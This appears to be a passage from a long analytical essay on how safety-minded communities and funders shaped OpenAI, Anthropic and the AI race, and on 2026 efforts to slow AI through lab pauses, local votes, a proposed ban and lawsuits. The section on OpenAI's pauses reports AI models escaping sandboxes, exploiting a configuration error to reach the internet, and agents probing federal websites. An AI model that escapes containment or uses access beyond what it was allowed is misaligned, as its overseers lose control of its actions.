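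Altman proposed five people to govern the new laboratory, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk suggested calling it "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of trial exhibits compiled by the journalist Hayden Field (2026). OpenAI opened as a non-profit in December 2015.

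Musk gave a more personal explanation in court in April 2026. He said OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had lost a power struggle and resented the company's success without him. Both could be true, since Musk was explaining why he helped to start OpenAI and the lawyer why Musk sued it. The emails are better evidence than either account because nobody wrote them for a jury, and they support what Musk said about the fear of Google. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) explains, and never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

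Rationalists were arguing with OpenAI's founders within a week of the launch. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted Musk telling an interviewer that many AIs would probably be better than a few, and objected to OpenAI's whole plan. In January 2016 someone sent Musk the post. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised its argument for his colleagues, writing that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything will help somebody unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its science would help with recruitment in the meantime. The criticism reached OpenAI's leaders quickly, but they took it as a reason to keep secrets later and carried on building.

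### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than the money. It had at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on spreading AI widely, citing Alexander's post, but by 2017 it no longer saw any clear disagreement.

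Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the grant page that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This was commendably frank, but Open Philanthropy was still relying partly on the judgment of people who worked for the organisation it was about to fund.

The money mattered to OpenAI, though it was never most of the budget. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune (2024). If the second figure includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly

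30 / (45 + 90) = 22%

of the total. The founders soon wanted far more than donors were likely to give. In September 2017, after they had discussed becoming a for-profit company, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis passed on what Altman had told her: the plan had annoyed Karnofsky, who might offer a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed himself. This is second-hand, but if it is accurate, a funder from effective altruism tried to keep OpenAI out of the market and failed. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft.

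### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. At least nine of their colleagues went with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn led the first investment round, which Anthropic (2021) announced that May. Moskovitz took part too, as did Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with no particular connection to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Anthropic then had about 40 staff, so it raised more than $14 million per employee in that round.

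Of the three laboratories, Anthropic had the closest financial ties to effective altruism, but its founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI are less well documented than Altman's reasons for starting it. Nobody has published a comparable collection of their emails. Anthropic's early announcements described its research plans and did not mention a quarrel.

### How distrust added competitors

The founders who distrusted a powerful laboratory repeatedly responded by starting another one, though they could also have tried to reform it or campaigned against it.

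| Year | New laboratory | Founders | Whom they distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI | Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others | Google and DeepMind |
| 2021 | Anthropic | The Amodeis and other OpenAI staff | Apparently OpenAI's leaders |
| 2023 | xAI | Musk | OpenAI and Google |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and others | Laboratories under commercial pressure |

None of these departures closed the laboratory that the founders distrusted, so each one added a competitor. Emails from 2017 show this process inside OpenAI. Musk, its main donor, wanted initial control of the planned company. Sutskever and Brockman turned the argument that had justified OpenAI's existence against him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", that he himself feared Hassabis might create one, and that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator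 if he chose to. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He left in 2018 and later founded xAI, another AI laboratory.

The founders probably had other motives besides distrust. Founding a laboratory can also bring wealth, fame and control, and "only I can be trusted with this" is a convenient belief for an ambitious person. The emails don't show how much each motive mattered, and the founders may not have known themselves.

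### How talk of a race can start one

A race can begin even if nobody wants one. Suppose that each of two laboratories can take its time or rush. If both take their time, the result is worth 4 to each of them, and if both rush, it is worth 2. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both would prefer to be careful together. But a laboratory that puts the chance of its rival rushing at *p* will expect

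4(1 − *p*) from taking its time, and

3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* from rushing.

Rushing is better once *p* is above one third. A rumour that raised a laboratory's estimate of *p* from 20% to 40% would be enough to start a race, and its rival, seeing the rush, would have good reason to rush too. Merton described the same self-fulfilling process among depositors in a bank run.

OpenAI's founders behaved rather like this. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, when Brockman asked how far to go in matching other companies' salaries, Musk told him to do whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. Fear of DeepMind made OpenAI pay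 more for researchers, which would have given DeepMind a reason to do the same.

A foreign rival had a similar effect. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news report that China wanted to lead in AI by 2030, and suggested this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from a non-profit to a company that also made hardware, and then, at some unknown date, to a government project.

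By 2022 Altman was using the same logic for ordinary business. In an October email reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he told the board he wanted to release a small language model soon, before the competitor Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding, and he did not mention safety in the passage.

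The race had some basis in fact, however, because Google was far ahead. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, reported that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. Nobody can know whether Google would have hurried if it had stayed so far ahead.

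### The case that AI would have come anyway

OpenAI's founders and early staff made the best case that they were not essential. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that neural networks, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been "right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. Six months later Karpathy went further: he thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that computing power might even be enough for AGI. He added that anyone could copy a published advance almost at once, so good ideas gave a laboratory no lasting lead.

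Demand for better video games produced the hardware. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto, which included Sutskever, used two gaming graphics cards to train a neural network that easily won an image-recognition contest. The images came from the internet, as did the text for later language models. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. Researchers then found that models improved predictably as they grew, which gave any company with enough money a reason to build a bigger one, whether or not writers like Bostrom had influenced it.

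Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. According to Hodson, Larry Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. The Chinese government also had its own plans for AI. With chips, data and money all increasing, somebody would have built large language models even without these communities.

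This explanation is very persuasive about whether AI would have arrived, but even with the chips available, someone had to risk a large sum on a single training run before it was clear that the result would be useful. People who expected AGI were unusually willing to do so. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might come within ten years. He said that some of those people wanted to donate and that there was a "very large appetite" to invest.

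The expectations did not have to be accurate to create momentum. In the same 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which it was not. He used predictions like this to argue for buying 5,000 chips, a number that turned out to be much too low.

### Cause, timing and leadership

People who say that these communities "created" the AI boom may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

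The claim that these communities caused AI progress is weak. Supporting it would require finding a necessary step that nobody else would have taken. The best candidate may be a method for training AI from human preferences, which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. Companies later used it to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots. People who were worried about these products made a real contribution to them, but other researchers had an obvious commercial reason to look for a similar method.

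The claim that they brought AI forward is more plausible. OpenAI scaled up the transformer sooner than Google did, and Google rushed out a chatbot after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. Some of the people who worried most about powerful AI also helped show that scaling up models was the quickest way to build it. Anthropic's 2021 announcement lists GPT-3, "scaling laws" (measurements of how models improve with size) and safety work among its team's earlier research.

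Altman once tweeted that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to speed up AGI, and that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that this may have been a taunt, as Yudkowsky had said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created. Because Altman had a motive to tease him, the tweet is poor evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. However, the Singularity Summit did bring Hassabis and Thiel together.

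A rough calculation suggests that the effect on timing was a matter of years rather than decades. Suppose that without these laboratories, the largest training runs at some date would have been ten times smaller. If the size of such runs quadruples every year, the rest of the industry would catch up in

log 10 / log 4 = 1.7 years.

If it only doubles every year, catching up would take 3.3 years. These numbers are illustrative, and the believers may also have increased the growth rate, which would make the delay longer. There were also small effects in the other direction. For example, in 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse.

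The best-supported claim is that the communities changed who leads. Thiel, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried backed laboratories when few others would have, and judging by the emails, OpenAI would very likely not have started when it did without the fear of Google. Without that funding and fear, today's leaders might well be Google's own researchers, Facebook and some Chinese companies. Path dependence would predict this pattern, in which early, fairly small events determine who wins but not whether anyone does.

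Whether they also changed the industry's norms is harder to judge. The leading laboratories employ alignment researchers and test their models for dangerous abilities, which might be much less common if advertising companies had led the field from the start. A good test would compare laboratories with ties to these communities to equally advanced ones without them, but hardly any of the latter exist. Some of the norms also proved fragile, since OpenAI stayed purely a non-profit for less than four years.

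### The momentum of 2026

Thomas Hughes looked for momentum in a system's money, equipment, skilled people and political allies, and AI now has a great deal of each. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and was preparing to go public. That is more than 6,000 times what it raised as a non-profit, though a valuation is not cash and depends on investors' hopes. The Associated Press story *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), which AM 870 The Answer carried, reports that Musk and Altman agreed on only one thing at the trial, that AI needed enormous sums of money. The stock market is now helping to finance chip factories and data centres around the world.

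Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that, as she recalled, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had attributed 39% of American economic growth in 2025 to data centres and AI. If that is roughly right, a sharp slowdown in AI would hurt many people who have never worked in it, and governments would hesitate to cause one.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which means growth of about

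(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 16% a year.

AI does not account for all of this demand, since data centres also store photographs and run websites. But utilities that build power stations and lines to meet it will want the expected customers to buy the electricity.

OpenAI's growth gives an idea of the change in chips and careers. In 2017, Sutskever asked for 5,000 chips. He expected the equipment to cost at most $12 million and thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had 55 staff at the time and about 3,000 by 2025. The industry is also spending on politics. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, has declared more than $75 million in donations and says it has raised $140 million.

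Most of the investors, electricians and chip designers in this system don't need to believe in superintelligence. They have contracts, mortgages and training that depend on AI continuing to grow, much as engineers and towns once depended on Chicago's power stations. Some of the equipment has other uses. A power line can supply a steelworks, and a data centre can run other software, though probably not enough to recover what AI companies have spent on specialised chips.

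Individuals still matter despite the momentum. Sun points out that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced systems, so their beliefs matter a good deal. Several laboratories also chose to pause or delay some of their work in 2026.

### Influence or respectability?

The defence of taking part is that someone was going to build AGI, and it was better for people who took the danger seriously to be involved. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that if transformative AI came within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good forecast. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety research at a leading laboratory would make the subject more legitimate and create better careers in it, and both happened.

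The board seat achieved less than its supporters might have hoped. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two of the four directors responsible had ties to effective altruism. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but a seat on the board gave them much less control than it had seemed to offer before the company gathered momentum, because OpenAI now depended on investors and employees who wanted him to stay.

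Critics say that the safety community made the race respectable. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to three big oil companies all founded by people very worried about climate change, which would make anyone suspect that "something was going wrong". Others in the community complain that in the early 2010s there was still a chance of letting DeepMind proceed slowly and alone, and that OpenAI ended that chance. Defenders reply that a race was coming anyway, and that the likely alternative was a field led by companies with no interest in safety.

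The founders' emails lend some support to the critics, because they show how useful a good cause was for hiring. Musk wrote that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract the best talent. In his draft, he admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal would matter more. When DeepMind was about to make rival offers, Altman reported that his recruits were cheerful because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He seems to have been sincere, since he also wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. Even a sincere concern for safety, though, can help a laboratory hire the people it needs to go faster.

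Much of the dispute depends on how easily a laboratory could have replaced its safety-minded staff. If others would have done the same technical work just as well, these people gained influence over safety by joining and did little to speed up AI. If they were exceptionally talented, as their salaries suggest, they probably made AI safer but also made it arrive sooner. Defenders of the laboratories sometimes claim both that the researchers are irreplaceable and that AI would have arrived just as soon without them. Both claims could be true if the researchers' rare skill was in safety alone, but many of Anthropic's founders had become known for building GPT-3.

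## Can organised groups still change the path of AI?

Organised groups have slowed or redirected technologies that governments and companies badly wanted. This was easiest when few people depended on the technology and a single funder could end it. Many people now depend on AI, and no single funder could end it. Even so, in 2026 two leading laboratories held back some of their own training, American voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them, and members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence. So far, these efforts have probably not delayed AI by much.

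### Three technologies that people slowed

In the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to develop an airliner that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. It would have made a sonic boom along its whole route. When the government tested the public's tolerance with more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Environmentalists joined the opposition, and economists as different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson objected to the subsidy.

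By March 1971 Boeing had a full-size mock-up and two unfinished prototypes of its supersonic airliner. The project depended on federal money, so Congress was able to end it by refusing to pay. The government had already spent roughly $1 billion, and thousands of people lost their jobs. Supporters had warned that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would take the lead. They did, but they gained little from it. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, partly because the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land in 1973.

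Biologists stopped even earlier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to put foreign genes into bacteria, and some of their colleagues feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in 1976.

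These biologists lost some months of work by stopping. The technique existed in only a few laboratories, and no company yet had a product to lose. The feared accidents did not happen, and officials later relaxed the rules.

Nuclear power was much harder to stop because so much of it already existed. About 70 reactors were running in the United States at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Opponents could rarely close these, but they could use licensing hearings, courts and state governments to make new ones slower and more expensive to build. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered. Protest was only one reason. Demand for electricity had also grown more slowly than expected, and high interest rates had made construction very costly. France, where a single state-owned utility built the reactors, came to get most of its electricity from them despite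 large protests.

Nuclear power also shows how much harm restraint can do. A utility finished the Shoreham plant on Long Island at a cost of about $6 billion, but local and state officials would not accept any evacuation plan. The plant never went into commercial operation, and customers paid much of the bill. In Germany, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that reactor closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

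### Katja Grace's case for slowing AI

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the AI forecaster Katja Grace complained that many people who thought AI might kill everyone had hardly considered trying to slow it down. They assumed that it was impossible, or that only extremists would try. Grace replied that people often hold back potentially profitable technologies, such as nuclear power, human cloning and some kinds of genetic research. She also pointed out that AI can be slowed without a worldwide ban, for example if researchers choose other projects or companies take more care before training a larger model.

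The usual objection is that if careful countries slow down, careless ones will win. Grace answered that this assumes the race is worth winning. If an unsafe superintelligence would kill the winner along with everyone else, a government that understood this would see nothing to gain from building it first.

Her answer works well if the danger is very high and rival governments agree that it is, but less well if they put the risk at 5% and expect the winner to dominate the world. The Soviet Union set a discouraging precedent when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The United States could let rivals go ahead with supersonic airliners, which offered prestige and perhaps some profit, but AI has obvious military uses. But a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is much harder to hide than a biology laboratory, which would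 make an agreement on AI easier to check.

Grace's position was unusual in 2022 but is now fairly common inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders. It warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

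### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

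A second pause followed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It restarted once it had dealt with the error. It has since held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

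In these pauses, as in the moratorium of 1974, the people doing the work stopped, added precautions and carried on. But the biologists' rules came to bind everyone who took money from the same funder, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to stop and when it is safe to resume. Outsiders have trouble even establishing the dates. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites, but OpenAI later said the pause was already five days old by then.

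### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because its chief executive wanted to go more slowly. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a full pause in AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because AI would do so much good.

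He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to safety-related projects.

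The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) also gives estimates for a second measure, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei has suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

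| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay buys so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. For six weeks its staff and its existing models will go on looking for better training methods, and the model they start in January can use whatever they find. If 2.5 days of a 42-day delay survive, the loss is only

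2.5 / 42 = 6%

of the time. A halt to all research for six weeks would have cost roughly six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than his model implies, and all these estimates are very uncertain.

Waiting periods do more because they apply repeatedly. Each wait postpones the use of a new model to improve the next one, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model for these estimates, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days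 is only about a third of a year.

The two to three days may understate the value of Anthropic's delay, because an estimate of when capabilities arrive doesn't include benefits to security and alignment. If the company uses the time to prevent the theft of its next model, it could deny a rival many months of progress. An additional 100 people doing alignment work for six weeks might also find a problem that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

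Some critics are not impressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) revises the 50 to 85 in light of the 14 days. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Moving 100 people is some evidence against this, since a company is unlikely to do that for show.

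One commenter there defended Anthropic for not stopping alone. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, the chance falls to 60%. But the calculation changes if others might follow. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, and Anthropic's stopping has a probability *q* of bringing one about, then stopping is better when

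0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8, or *q* > 2/3.

Hardly anyone thinks *q* is that high. These numbers also depend on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals, and people at every laboratory tend to believe this about their own.

Amodei thinks one company can influence others. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. Thomas Hughes counts skilled people among the things that give a technology its momentum, and such people can take their skills elsewhere. But this pressure works best for practices that require little sacrifice. No company has yet shown that it would give up its place in the AI race to please job applicants.

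The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could not slow down for that long without being overtaken. Lifland would therefore stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

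Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. Leaders can apparently use rivalry to justify moving fast whether their country is ahead or behind.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten American states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a report that only one town sided with the data centres. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already angry and well organised, so the results don't show how common opposition is across American towns, but they are still remarkable for votes in ten states.

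Hardly any of the reported concerns were about superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Texas voters were also angry about public money going to data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural people saw the same politicians close their schools and give billions to data centres. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost $3.3 billion.

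A local vote can keep a data centre out of one town, but the developer can usually build it in another. Local votes will have little effect on AI unless so many places refuse that developers run out of good sites with enough power. Opponents of nuclear power had a similar effect in some states, where each delay raised the cost of the next reactor. But a data centre is easier to move than a power station, because its customers can be on another continent.

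### A proposed ban and two lawsuits

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would create a Department of AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

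Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would forbid, and that the bill's sponsors admit this. If so, the bill would threaten products that people and businesses rely on, which would give it many more opponents than a ban on something nobody has built. A ban with a narrower definition would avoid this problem but might take effect too late. The sponsors face this dilemma because the systems that worry them most are improved versions of the ones already on sale.

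Congress was also in a much stronger position in 1971. Boeing's airliner project needed public money every year and would have ended without it, so opponents won as soon as Congress stopped paying. AI companies have private investors, so the companies can continue unless Congress passes a law to stop them and either the president signs it or two thirds of both houses override a veto.

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have said that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings,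 which for years helped laboratories recruit idealistic staff and look responsible, may now become evidence against them. But a judge would have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice. Executives may also decide to say less about the danger.

EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. This request is more modest, and a judge can deal with it more easily because it concerns past events and remedies a court can check.

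### Experts or crowds?

People in AI safety have mostly tried to persuade insiders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired leading researchers to test models. But Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the European Union moved to delay parts of its act. Officials who face no public pressure on an issue can drop it when the government changes or the industry complains.

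In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2025) argues against a mass movement because knowledge of which policies would make AI safer soon goes out of date. A movement that had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power for training, would now be demanding something useless. Experts can change their minds, but supporters who have marched for one demand may see a new one as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety campaigners would have no such measure because nobody can see the risk of extinction go down.

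Leicht also expects other causes to take over a movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or big companies, and these worries make better slogans than loss of control does. A politician could then satisfy the movement with a law that does little for safety.

Leicht's most interesting argument is that activists' influence depends on seeming sincere. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition, led by people like Steve Bannon, looked genuine. A politician does not care much about 5,000 activists as voters but may take them as a sign of what millions think. If the politician learns that a few rich donors recruited and trained those activists, they become evidence only of the donors' money. Genuine opponents would then lose credibility too.

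Finally, he fears that the public will judge careful researchers by the wildest protesters. An event like the April attack on Sam Altman's home could have this effect. He would prefer many groups that each speak for people with a specific interest, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

Supporters of a movement reply that the industry now spends so much on politics that experts cannot win by argument alone. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to trust the industry. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, thinks technical people underestimate how much the public can understand. She adds that the climate movement includes lobbyists, shareholders and people who block roads, and holds together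 because they all want less warming.

Rogers accepts that radical groups can either help moderate ones or discredit them. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways in 2021, with making home insulation a prominent issue, although the public disliked the group. More moderate organisations then made progress. But British energy bills rose sharply at about the same time, which would have increased interest in insulation anyway. Leicht replies that radicals help moderates only when people can tell the two apart, which people will not do if the same donors fund both.

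PauseAI UK's leader, Joseph Miller, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with huge public support and defeated an industry that seemed essential to the economy. But the campaign took 20 years to ban the slave trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery, which is longer than people who expect superintelligence in 2028 think they have.

Leicht is persuasive about the danger of insiders manufacturing a popular movement, but the question of whether to start one is now partly obsolete. In 2026, voters turned against data centres for their own reasons, and a senator proposed a ban that many in the safety field would have thought hopeless a few years earlier. Safety groups now have to decide whether to join this backlash, and on what terms.

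### Power bills, children, jobs and extinction

People can work together without agreeing on their reasons. Friedman could oppose a subsidy for Boeing without caring about birds or noise. But that coalition had an unusually simple task, because every member wanted the same vote from Congress. People who oppose AI want different things, so a company or government could satisfy some of them and not the rest.

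| Concern | What might satisfy it | Would that slow the most capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Power bills and pollution | Data centres that pay for their own clean electricity, or go elsewhere | Only if most places refuse them |
| Children | Age limits and safer chatbots | Hardly at all |
| Jobs | Limits on automation, or payments to people who lose work | Limits might, but payments would not |
| Extinction | Limits on building the most capable systems | Yes |

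Homeowners worried about electricity are probably the least reliable allies for people worried about extinction. If a developer offers to build its own power station and cut local taxes, many of these homeowners will reasonably accept. Parents may be satisfied once chatbots stop flirting with teenagers. Workers have more in common with safety campaigners, because the general abilities that make an AI dangerous also make it good at people's jobs. A union can still settle for compensation, but a limit on capabilities would protect its members more fully.

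Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety, fears that an alliance would leave safety advocates outnumbered by passionate people who understand the problem poorly. He mentioned the dispute over how much water data centres use. The risk is real because far more people pay electricity bills than have read about alignment. A senator with time for one AI law will probably choose the one that more voters have asked for. If safety campaigners kept their allies by repeating a claim they think is false, they would also damage the expert reputation that Leicht wants them to protect.

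There is less evidence for displacement than one might expect, though. The broad opposition that saved state AI laws in 2025 protected rules on both child safety and catastrophic risk. The Sanders bill is mainly about superintelligence, even though Sanders is best known for campaigning about wages and corporate power. Public anger about one harm seems to have made some politicians more willing to listen to warnings about another, at least while they are in opposition and do not have to choose.

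Such a coalition might hold together better around shared methods than around shared fears. Independent testing, whistleblower protection and legal liability would help a parent whose child has been harmed, a worker dismissed because of a faulty system and a researcher who finds that a model is deceiving its operators, and none of them would have to accept another's forecast. But these measures would mostly make AI companies more careful. People who want to stop superintelligence altogether would still have to win support for that separately.
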